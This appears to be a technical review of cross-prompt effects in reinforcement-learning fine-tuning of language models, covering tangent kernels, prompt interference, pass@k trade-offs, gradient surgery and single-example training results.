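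Tomihari then proves that if all such inner products are non-negative, the representation component of a positively rewarded sample raises the sampled token more than any other, in every context. Because the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, Tomihari argues that these updates strengthen its existing preferences and make it more confident in general. In an experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell in every epoch of reinforcement learning, and the model's answers became less varied.

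The proof supports a weaker conclusion than the argument. d(h) averages to zero over the model's own samples, so the pushes would cancel if every answer had the same r̂. Confidence at h rises only to the extent that the reward favors tokens already likely there. Even then, the representation component raises those same tokens at h', where they may be unlikely, and raising an unlikely token flattens the distribution. The argument works best where different contexts have similar likely tokens. This is often the case at the start of answers, which is where Tomihari measured entropy.

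The experiment also does not isolate the effect of training on one prompt on the answers to another. A tilted posterior is usually more concentrated than the reference policy, so entropy would probably fall even if the policy were a table with a separate row for each prompt. A better test would be to measure entropy on untrained prompts before and after training.

Answers with a negative weight can raise confidence in another way. Ren and Sutherland show that when training lowers the probability of one answer in a softmax model, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other answer was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the penalized answer was already improbable, so it should be milder in reinforcement learning, where the model samples the answers itself, than in methods that use a fixed set of bad answers.

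### From trained prompts to a new one

These formulas cover one update. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the whole course of training in a simplified model. In this model, the policy picks a reasoning strategy k from a fixed list, then writes an answer using it. Each strategy has a weight vector θ_k, and its logit on prompt x is the inner product of θ_k with a feature vector φ(x). Training changes the weight vectors but not the features.

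The overlap between a new prompt x' and a training prompt x_i is

c(x',x_i) = ⟨φ(x'), φ(x_i)⟩ / ||φ(x_i)||²

In this model, the tangent kernel is the inner product of the features, so the overlap is the kernel between the two prompts divided by the kernel of the training prompt with itself. For the two-number network, this ratio is one half, as found above.

Suppose that the features of different training prompts are orthogonal, meaning that their inner products are zero. Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 then says that at any time t in training,

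π_t(k|x') ∝ π_0(k|x') Π_i [ π_t(k|x_i) / π_0(k|x_i) ]^c(x',x_i)

where π_0 is the policy before training. For each training prompt, one takes the factor by which the strategy's probability has changed, raises it to the power of the overlap, and multiplies the results into the new prompt's original probability. The values are then rescaled to sum to one.

The proof uses the fact that every gradient step changes θ_k by a linear combination of the training prompts' feature vectors. Because those vectors are orthogonal, the change in a strategy's logit at x' is the sum of its changes at the training prompts, each multiplied by that prompt's overlap with x'. Subtracting one strategy's logit change from another's gives the change in their log-odds, and exponentiating gives the product.

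Take one training prompt and two strategies, and let training move the first strategy from 0.2 to 0.8 on that prompt. Its probability has grown by a factor of 4, and the other strategy's has shrunk to a quarter. On a new prompt where both start at 0.5, the result depends on the overlap:

| Overlap | Factor for first strategy | Factor for second strategy | First strategy on new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
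| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.20 |

With an overlap of 1, the new prompt's probability ends above the training prompt's 0.8, because training transfers the change in log-odds and the new prompt started higher. Small overlaps add up. If ten training prompts each have an overlap of 0.05 with the new prompt and each move from 0.2 to 0.8, together they bring the new prompt to 0.80.

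### The reward an untrained prompt inherits

Cheng and colleagues also work out where training ends. Under their assumptions, each training prompt reaches an exact tilted posterior over strategies, with a strategy's final success rate as its reward. (This differs slightly from the tilted posterior over whole responses, which would also favor strategies that the reference model already carried out well.) On a new prompt, training converges to

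π(k|x') ∝ π_ref(k|x') exp( (1/β) Σ_i c(x',x_i) R(x_i,k) )

where R(x_i,k) is the final success rate of strategy k on training prompt x_i, and zero if the strategy is not valid there. The new prompt's answers have the form of a tilted posterior, but their reward is a sum of other prompts' rewards, weighted by overlap. The true reward on x' does not enter the formula. The per-prompt account is right about x' only if the inherited reward differs from the true one by the same amount for every strategy.

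The formula also implies that weak overlaps can have large effects when β is small. With a single training prompt, an overlap of c has the same effect as training directly on x' with the training prompt's rewards and a penalty of β/c. At β = 0.01, an overlap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a fully successful strategy by exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training runs usually stop well before this limit, so the product formula describes them better because it uses the changes that have actually happened.

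As β approaches zero, the model's probability on x' concentrates on the strategies with the largest overlap-weighted support, which keep the same relative proportions as in the reference policy. If one of these strategies works on x', the model can improve there without training on it, but if none does, the model loses every strategy that worked. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics helped some other tasks and hurt others, which agrees qualitatively with this account.

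### What the theorem assumes

With frozen features, training changes only something like the last layer of a network, so only Tomihari's representation component remains. The same analysis applies to the whole network if each prompt's gradients replace its features, but only while those gradients stay nearly constant. The gradient component would then also mix strategies, so a growing preference for one strategy on x could produce a preference for a different one on x', which a single number per pair of prompts cannot describe.

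The features of real prompts are not orthogonal if their average similarity is 0.61 or 0.66. Cheng and colleagues say they assume orthogonality for clarity and that the analysis extends to linearly independent features, meaning that no prompt's feature vector is a linear combination of the others'. The overlaps then become the coefficients of the linear combination of training features that comes closest to φ(x').

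Linear independence is still a strong condition, because it cannot hold when there are more training prompts than feature dimensions. Last-layer features typically have a few thousand dimensions, while Cheng and colleagues trained on 48,000 mathematics problems. A full network has billions of weights, which give it far more capacity to fit prompts independently. When independence fails, the training prompts may not all reach their targets, and the amortization gap returns. The shared logit is the extreme case, since its two prompts have identical features.

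The theorem also assumes that training follows the average gradient in infinitely small steps, with no sampling noise. A real model does not choose from a fixed list of strategies before it starts to write, so the overlap between two real prompts is hard to define, let alone measure.

### How linear real fine-tuning is

Applying the one-step formula over many steps requires the model's outputs to change roughly linearly with its weights and the tangent kernel to stay roughly the same during training. Extending the theorem to whole networks requires the same two approximations. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) tested both on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. The model was fine-tuned on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and both properties held consistently on eight.

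Malladi and colleagues used a loose standard for linearity. A linearized copy of the model, which keeps only the first-order effect of the weight changes, had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The approximation tended to fail when the prompt fitted the task badly, as when the prompt for sorting questions by type was just a colon. They suggest that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the weights need to change less.

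Results for larger models look better. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors of 0.018 or less for DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two simple tasks. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) reports larger discrepancies for RoBERTa-base trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. On a sentiment task with two labels, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and its linearized copy's was 0.54. For comparison, the KL divergence of a certain prediction from an even split is only 0.69.

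Rahimi Afzal and colleagues reduced the discrepancy by penalizing the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. A strong penalty brought it down to 0.32 but also lowered accuracy by about two points. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning constrains the model's answers instead of its weights, so it is not guaranteed to have the same effect.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) tracked how the kernel changed during LoRA fine-tuning of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. By the paper's own theorem, a similarity of 0.99 still allows an error of about 14% relative to the kernel's overall size. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the kernel's largest entries, so the small entries that link unrelated prompts could change considerably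 with little effect on it.

They also used the kernel to pick 9,000 general examples likely to help with a specialist field such as medicine or law, starting from 1,000 training examples in that field. Adding the general examples raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, while the specialist examples alone raised it by 0.8. Randomly chosen examples helped too, but less. This is fairly direct evidence that gradient similarity predicts which examples will improve the answers to others.

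All of this evidence comes from supervised training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding for reinforcement learning, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on automatically checked rewards. For most of the weights, a straight line over training steps explained more than 70% of the variation, and straight lines fit the log-probabilities of individual tokens about as well. In supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, a straight line typically explained around 40% of the variation in a weight.

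A network can follow a straight path over time without responding linearly to its weights. The path was straight even for weights that changed by more than 5%, and the researchers concluded that small updates were not the main cause. They attributed it to noisy rewards, which leave only the most common patterns with a consistent effect. If they are right, one prompt's influence on another should tend to accumulate over a run instead of averaging out.

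The choice of optimizer matters as well. Under plain gradient descent, K(x,x') is the transpose of K(x',x), so influence runs in both directions. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry theorem of this kind for models that handle both images and text. Most language models, however, train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which replaces the kernel with

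⟨ ∇f(x'), sign(∇f(x)) ⟩

where f is one output of the network. This kernel is not symmetric, so training on x can change the answers to x' more than training on x' changes the answers to x. Later in training the approximation breaks down, and Malladi and colleagues cite a result that with large batches no fixed kernel describes Adam at all.

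## Interference between prompts during training

Some updates that improve the answers to one prompt make the answers to another worse. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, give a test for this in tasks with right and wrong answers. Let p(x) be the probability that a single sampled answer to prompt x is correct, and ∇p(x) its gradient with respect to the network's weights. For two prompts they define

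κ(x,x') = ⟨∇p(x), ∇p(x')⟩

A small step of size η along ∇p(x) raises the success probability on x and changes the success probability on x' by about ηκ(x,x'). Raising the success probability on one prompt therefore raises it on the other if κ is positive and lowers it if κ is negative, in which case the prompts interfere.

The sign of κ depends on both the tangent kernel and which answers are correct, so prompts can interfere because the network treats them as similar. In a toy example, Barakat and colleagues take an easy and a hard prompt whose features have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but whose correct answers are opposite. The two prompts' success gradients have a cosine similarity of −0.98.

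The definition leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, the same test works if the gradient of each prompt's score J_x replaces ∇p(x).

### Ray interference

The idea comes from reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, measured interference by the cosine between two tasks' gradients and worked out a minimal case. An agent faces two situations and has two actions. Action 1 is right in the first situation, and action 2 is right in the second. Each situation has its own weight, θ₁ or θ₂, and a shared weight θ₃ favors action 1 in both. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), the success probabilities are

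J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃) and J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Raising θ₃ helps in the first situation and hurts in the second, and the cosine between the two gradients is −½ at every setting of the weights. Under gradient ascent on J₁ + J₂ in very small steps, success in the first situation changes at the rate

dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1−J₁)² − J₁(1−J₁)J₂(1−J₂)

The first term is the progress from the situation's own gradient, and the second is the damage from the other situation's gradient. If J₁ is 0.05 and J₂ is 0.5, J₁ falls at a rate of 0.007 while J₂ rises at 0.113. Training favors the better-learned situation until its gradient fades. By then the agent rarely succeeds in the other situation, and progress is very slow because the agent learns from its own successes. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, total success grows more than 600 times more slowly than when both are 0.5.

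Schaul and colleagues named the effect "ray interference" because their plot of the learning paths looks a little like a ray (the fish). In their simulations with eight situations, the agent mostly learned them one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

The plateaus occur only with both interference and learning that depends on the agent's own success. Schaul and colleagues eliminated the interference by giving each situation separate weights. When they instead trained the agent on the correct actions by supervised learning, the plateaus disappeared even though the cosine stayed at −½.

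Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found a similar pattern in the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained it on one hard mathematics problem, alone or with one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem made the model much slower to learn the hard one, while a closely related easy problem did less harm. They also trained on 256 hard problems with and without 256 easy ones. With the easy problems, the share of hard problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose faster at first but plateaued lower than without them.

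### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Developers sometimes train directly for pass@k when a program can check several attempts. Earlier experiments had found that this training can raise pass@k while lowering pass@1. Barakat and colleagues noted that this result is puzzling, because the two goals never conflict on a single prompt.

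All k answers fail with probability (1−p)^k, so pass@k on one prompt is 1 − (1−p)^k. By the chain rule, its gradient is

k(1−p)^(k−1) ∇p

The weight w = k(1−p)^(k−1) is never negative, so on each prompt the pass@k gradient points the same way as the pass@1 gradient or is zero. If the policy were a table with a separate row for each prompt, a small step along the pass@k gradient could never lower accuracy on any prompt.

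The conflict appears only in the average over prompts. Let P₁ and P_k be the average pass@1 and pass@k, so that ∇P₁ = E_x[∇p(x)] and ∇P_k = E_x[w(x)∇p(x)]. Define the agreement of a prompt as

a(x) = ⟨∇p(x), ∇P₁⟩

This is κ(x,x') averaged over x', and it is negative if improving x tends to lower average accuracy. Taking the inner product of the two average gradients gives Proposition 4.1 of the paper:

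⟨∇P_k, ∇P₁⟩ = E[ w(x)a(x) ] = E[w] ||∇P₁||² + cov(w, a)

The second equality follows from the definition of covariance and the fact that a(x) averages to ||∇P₁||². The first term on the right cannot be negative, so the gradients conflict only when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. A negative covariance means that prompts with large weights tend to have low agreement. The weight is largest where p is small, so pass@k training lowers pass@1 when the prompts the model rarely solves interfere strongly enough with the rest.

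For example, take two easy prompts with p = 0.9 and gradient (1, 0), one hard prompt with p = 0.1 and gradient (−1, 0.5), and k = 4. The weight is 4 × 0.1³ = 0.004 on each easy prompt and 4 × 0.9³ = 2.916 on the hard one. The average gradients are

∇P₁ = (0.333, 0.167) and ∇P₄ = (−0.969, 0.486)

and their inner product is −0.323 + 0.081 = −0.242. A step of size 0.05 along ∇P₄ has the following effect, if each success probability changes linearly:

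| Prompt | Weight | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@4 before | Pass@4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (each of two) | 0.004 | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| Hard | 2.916 | 0.100 | 0.161 | 0.344 | 0.504 |
| Average of all three | | 0.633 | 0.621 | 0.781 | 0.834 |

The easy prompts each lose almost five points of accuracy, but four attempts still nearly always include a success, so the loss hardly affects pass@4. Training for pass@1 would weight all three prompts equally and move the parameters in roughly the opposite direction.

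In this example the gradients already conflict at k = 2. Barakat and colleagues prove that if every strongly interfering prompt is harder than every other prompt, the gradients conflict whenever k is large enough. They also prove that if no prompts interfere with each other, the pass@k gradients agree for all k.

### Experiments on mathematics and code

Barakat and colleagues first looked for this conflict without training either model. They sampled 32 answers to each of 2,000 competition problems from two models and computed gradients for the final hidden layer only. They then kept the problems that a model almost always solved (easy) or almost never solved (hard). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones, and the average agreement was +0.0028 with equal weights and −0.0011 with pass@k weights. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 627 easy problems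 and only 29 hard ones, the averages were +0.030 and −0.274. The sign also flipped at every other pair of cutoffs they tried on the Llama model.

These results depend on the hard problems, whose gradients are poorly measured. For the Qwen model, the cutoff for a hard problem was a 5% success rate, so each of the 29 hard problems had at most one correct answer in 32. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) shows that having so few correct answers can exaggerate differences in gradient similarity. In an earlier comparison, gradients from easy problems had seemed 2.33 times as similar to one another as those from problems that models fail to learn, but the ratio fell to 1.54 when the numbers of correct answers were equal. Noise alone should scatter the agreement scores around zero, but on both models the hard problems' scores cluster below zero, so the direction of the effect is more credible than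 its size.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five independent runs, each running for 500 steps on 2,000 problems. They adjusted a small set of added weights and tested the model on 500 other problems, sampling 32 answers per problem.

| Step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the two average gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
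| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.65 (95% confidence intervals of about ±0.5 points). The per-prompt account cannot explain the fall. With right-or-wrong rewards, a tilted posterior never gives correct answers less probability than the reference policy does, and in a tabular policy the row for an untrained prompt would not change. The fall must therefore come from shared parameters, and the negative cosines suggest that the mechanism is the one in Proposition 4.1. But noisy updates can also damage a model without any systematic conflict between prompts. Training the same model for pass@1 on the same problems would show how much of the fall is due to the pass@k weights.

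On the paper's programming tasks, interfering pairs made up 5.6% of all pairs among 164 problems for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 23.3% among 60 problems for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are less reliable than they look. The most strongly interfering pair for the Qwen model consists of two problems on which every sampled answer was correct. A success probability of 1 cannot rise further, so its gradient is zero, and the measured gradients of such problems are probably mostly sampling noise.

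### How often gradients conflict

Counting negative cosines between gradients can also mislead when the cosines are close to zero. *GUPO* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of different prompts in the same batch during GRPO training. Of 563 pairs, 262 (46.5%) had a negative cosine. About half would be negative if the gradients' directions were unrelated, so this share alone is not evidence of systematic conflict. The paper also measured how much one update from each batch improved the model's predictions on a validation set. The median improvement was lower for batches with many conflicting pairs, and some of those batches made the model worse.

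Other measurements show little conflict. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients of correct and incorrect answers, both within one prompt and across the training data, and found little interference. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and for question answering stayed close to zero throughout joint training, yet performance on mathematics later dropped. The paper concludes that the damage is concentrated in parts of the network, so a cosine over all the weights can miss it.

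A near-zero cosine also allows for slow damage, since small effects can add up over hundreds of updates.

### Different wordings of the same task

Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can still produce conflicting gradients. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) measured this conflict in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, using several templates that each phrase the same example as a different instruction. The gradients for different templates had a mean cosine of 0.54. On 57 to 64% of the trainable parameters, at least two templates gave gradients with opposite signs. The conflict was strongest in the network's earliest layers.

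This training was supervised instruction tuning, not reinforcement learning. The positive cosine also means that a small step on one wording helps the other, so the result doesn't show interference as Barakat and colleagues define it. The cosine can be positive even when the gradients have opposite signs on many individual weights. If the signs were random, the gradients from just three templates would differ in sign on 75% of the weights. These opposite signs do partly cancel the update. Sadrieh (2026) estimates in his master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, that averaging the templates' gradients discards about a fifth of their magnitude.

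The 0.54 figure probably doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that supervised gradients from different tasks have positive cosines because they share a dominant direction. GRPO weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the average for that prompt. These weights sum to zero, so under the paper's assumptions the shared direction cancels. The near-zero cosines in other reinforcement learning experiments fit this argument, but nobody seems to have repeated the template measurement with reinforcement learning.

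Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested whether the disagreement matters. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other tasks. Using a single template per batch worked better than putting all the wordings of an example into one batch. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct text, this method raised the smallest Llama model's score on its worst template to 0.363, from 0.210 when training used only one template for each dataset. But under every method, the gap between the best and worst wording remained at 40 to 57% of performance.

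### A delay or a different final policy

The final policy can still be correct even if gradients have negative inner products during training. In Schaul and colleagues' example, the gradients conflict at every point, yet the only stable end point is where both success probabilities are 1. Each situation has its own weight, so the network can eventually succeed in both, and interference only slows training. The same is true of the two-number network trained on both A and B, where the drift on B is temporary.

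The shared logit is different because both prompts depend on its only parameter. At the joint optimum, where the first answer has probability 0.73, the gradient is +0.098 for prompt A and −0.098 for prompt B. Training stops because these gradients cancel, even though both prompts are still off target.

This is an instance of a general rule. When training has converged, the average gradient is zero. If one prompt's own gradient g is still not zero, the other prompts' gradients must sum to −g, and the inner product of g with that sum is −||g||², which is negative. A conflict that persists at convergence therefore marks an amortization gap. If every prompt's gradient vanishes instead, the earlier conflicts only cost time. (Prompts can also get stuck away from their best answers with vanishing gradients, as on Schaul and colleagues' plateaus, so a small gradient alone doesn't prove success.)

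A delay still matters if training stops early, because a prompt whose success rate was falling at that point is left with a lower one. The pass@8 runs ended with pass@1 still falling and the cosine at its most negative. Barakat and colleagues caution that their result concerns one policy at a time, and that pass@1 might stabilize or recover with more training. Recovery is possible on the trained problems, since a model that always answers them correctly maximizes both pass@1 and pass@8.

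Training on some prompts can worsen a model's answers to others, and no gradient corrects this for prompts outside the current training data. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained models on one problem at a time. When a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that had moved on to a third problem was retrained on the first, its success on the first rose, but it got worse at others it had already learned.

### Gradient surgery and reweighting

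Gradient surgery edits conflicting gradients before the optimizer adds them up. The standard version, PCGrad, checks each pair of tasks. If their gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative inner product, it removes from g₁ the part that points against g₂:

g₁' = g₁ − ( ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / ||g₂||² ) g₂

Surgery does the same to g₂ and adds the results. For example, if an easy prompt has gradient (1, 0) and the hard prompt from the pass@4 example has gradient (−1, 0.5), surgery turns them into (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5), which sum to (0.2, 0.9). This sum has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so a small step along it raises success on both prompts.

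Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, tried gradient surgery in reinforcement learning on a mixture of mathematics and chat. They compared ordinary mixing with surgery on the whole gradient and with surgery applied separately to each module of the network, such as an attention block. They averaged the results across mathematics, chat, instruction following and general knowledge.

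| Model | Ordinary mixing | Surgery on the whole gradient | Surgery by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |

Gradient surgery itself produced almost all of the gain, and applying it module by module added little. Modular surgery raised chat scores most, by 9.4 points on Llama and 12.6 on Qwen. Math scores changed by about a point or less, falling on Llama and rising on Qwen.

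The reported gains may come from poorly tuned baselines. Sadrieh's thesis cites large studies in which standard training matched specialized multi-task methods once researchers had tuned the weight of each task. Cai and colleagues partly address this by varying the proportions of the data, and even with 90% mathematics, the mixed model did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. Gradient surgery also has little to remove when gradients are nearly orthogonal. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found such gradients in preference training of models that both interpret and generate images, and PCGrad gave about the same results there as adding the gradients.

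Gradient surgery cannot close an amortization gap, and it can stop training before it reaches the best compromise. In the shared-logit network, any two conflicting gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so surgery reduces both to zero. Starting from the reference policy, training would stop right after the first step, with an average score near 0.75 instead of the 0.81 at the joint optimum.

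Reweighting prompts is simpler, but its results are mixed. Guo and colleagues gave more weight to prompts whose gradients they could estimate with more certainty. Across three models, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.8 to 3.0 points over ordinary GRPO. But their best setting kept 90% of the weighting uniform, and the method targets uncertain gradients rather than conflicting ones, so the gains don't clearly come from less interference. *ASTOR* (2026) cites earlier work in which sampling tasks in proportion to their gradient size brought no consistent gain. Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the pass@k weights or reducing them on interfering prompts, but have not tested either.

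Giving a problem extra weight cannot help if the model never solves it, because there is no correct answer to learn from. Qu and colleagues found that training for pass@k did not make more hard problems solvable, and that larger values of k did worse. They had success with adding versions of the hard problems that included the opening of a human-written solution. The model could then sometimes succeed, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the hint. This transfer between prompts countered the interference from the easy problems. The share of hard problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts was about 13% higher than with any of the mixtures of hard and easy problems.

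## Reinforcement learning on a few prompts that changes many

If a training run uses a single prompt, every change in the model's answers to other prompts is a cross-prompt effect, because all the updates come from that one prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. The model is weak by current standards, but the design isolates the effect of shared weights better than training on a large dataset does.

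### One algebra problem

The training problem is to find the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail, given a different pressure on a smaller sail at a known speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2048. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8, although 12.7 is closer. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of this problem and sampled eight answers to each copy. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched 12.8 and 0 otherwise. They used a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.001 and an equally weighted entropy bonus, which favors policies that spread their probability over more tokens. They tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on five other mathematics benchmarks.

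| Training data | Number of problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The algebra problem | 1 | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| A geometry problem | 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both problems | 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| A set that includes both | 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, comes from training on the geometry problem, but training on the algebra problem did almost as well. The researchers picked the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the scores of all the trained models. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt would have stayed at 36.0%.

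Training on the algebra problem also raised accuracy on other topics, from 24.2% to 79.0% on number theory and from 39.0% to 56.1% on geometry. A problem's topic was a poor predictor of how much it would help. One number theory problem raised number theory accuracy to only 66.1%, while a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training on the geometry problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8%, whereas training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

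The gains also continued after the model had solved the training problem. Before step 100, it was already answering the algebra problem correctly almost every time, but its average on the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the geometry problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus. Under GRPO, the reward gives no gradient when all eight answers are correct, but the bonus keeps the answers varied enough for an occasional mistake. GRPO also divides each answer's weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single wrong answer among eight gets about two and a half times the weight it would get in an evenly split group. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

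### How much of the gain comes from format

Before training, the model put a final answer in the required box on only about 60% of MATH500 problems, and up to 40% of its responses ended in long repetitions. To see how much of the gain came from fixing these failures, Wang and colleagues rewarded any response from which a program could extract a final answer, right or wrong. Training on the algebra problem with this reward raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4%, an increase 80% as large as the one from rewarding correct answers. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the increase was two thirds as large.

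Training on format made the model reach correct answers more often, in addition to teaching it to box them. A second language model that accepted correct answers outside the box scored the original model at 35.8%, practically the same as the automatic grader did, so the original model's errors were mostly wrong answers rather than correct answers left unboxed.

In another control, training on the algebra problem with only the entropy bonus and no reward raised MATH500 accuracy by 27.4 points, to 63.4%, after 20 steps. Further training reduced accuracy to zero. The exact optimum of this objective gives every token the same probability, so accuracy improved while training was pushing the model toward random text. The researchers suspect that this gain also came from format, and perhaps a little extra randomness was enough to break the repetitions.

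The content of the training problem mattered too. When they trained on the cube root alone, MATH500 accuracy reached 65.4%, no better than with the format reward. When they used the wrong label 4, which the model could learn to produce, its best MATH500 accuracy was 57.0%. With a wrong label that it could never guess, the best was 64.4%, so learning one wrong answer apparently lowered accuracy by about seven points on 500 other problems.

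Much of the improvement was possible without changing any weights. The model scored 59.0% when its prompt included the algebra problem and a self-generated solution. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.4% with the same example in its prompt, compared with 79.2% after training.

### Dependence on the base model

The effect is smaller when training starts from other models. Training on the algebra problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500. It raised the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen model, which had already learned to present its answers properly, from 73.4% to 74.6%.

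In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several such results on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found that very little training data and unreliable rewards help mainly on tasks where the original model already has a high pass@k. For example, random rewards raised Qwen's MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 57.5% but lowered Llama's from 32.5% to 26.8%. Correct rewards improved both models.

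Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 21.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But memorization doesn't explain all the gains, because random rewards also raised scores on logic puzzles that neither model could complete from memory, from 27.2% to 53.6% for Qwen and from 60.4% to 69.2% for Llama. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing ability predicts these effects better than contamination does.

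The choice of example still matters. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one.

### Tokens shared by many answers

Some of what carries over can be simple. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a large set of mathematics problems and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American competition. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model consistently opened its answers with "Alright", while the original model's openings varied widely. When the researchers made the original model begin with "Alright" and write the rest itself, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, which is about 35% of the gain from training.

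They then let the original model write each answer but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Replacing a few tokens can redirect a whole answer because the model continues from whatever has already been written.

Tomihari's analysis implies that a habit such as an opening word should transfer easily through the last layer. Zhang and colleagues found evidence against a simpler explanation, general overconfidence. Sharpening the original model's distribution by weighting answers by the fourth power of their probability raised scores by 2 to 4 points on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME problems.

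### Gibberish and the entropy bonus

Late in the one-problem experiment, the model's answers to the algebra problem deteriorated. By step 1,860 they mixed the correct calculation with fragments of code and unrelated words in several languages. Its answers to test problems stayed readable, and its MATH500 accuracy was 74.0%.

If the objective had only the reward and the KL penalty, such answers would be far from the exact target. In that target, correct answers would keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy, which almost never writes this kind of text.

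The entropy bonus changes the target. Let α be its weight, taken as positive. The score on prompt x is then

J_x(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − α log π(y|x) ]

Collecting the terms in log π(y|x) gives

J_x(π) = −(α+β) Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) exp(r(x,y)/(α+β)) ) ]

From here the derivation is the same as without the bonus, a case for which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the proof. The only optimum is

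π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) exp( r(x,y)/(α+β) )

This is the ordinary tilted posterior when α = 0. It is the uniform distribution when β = 0 and there is no reward, as in the run with only an entropy bonus.

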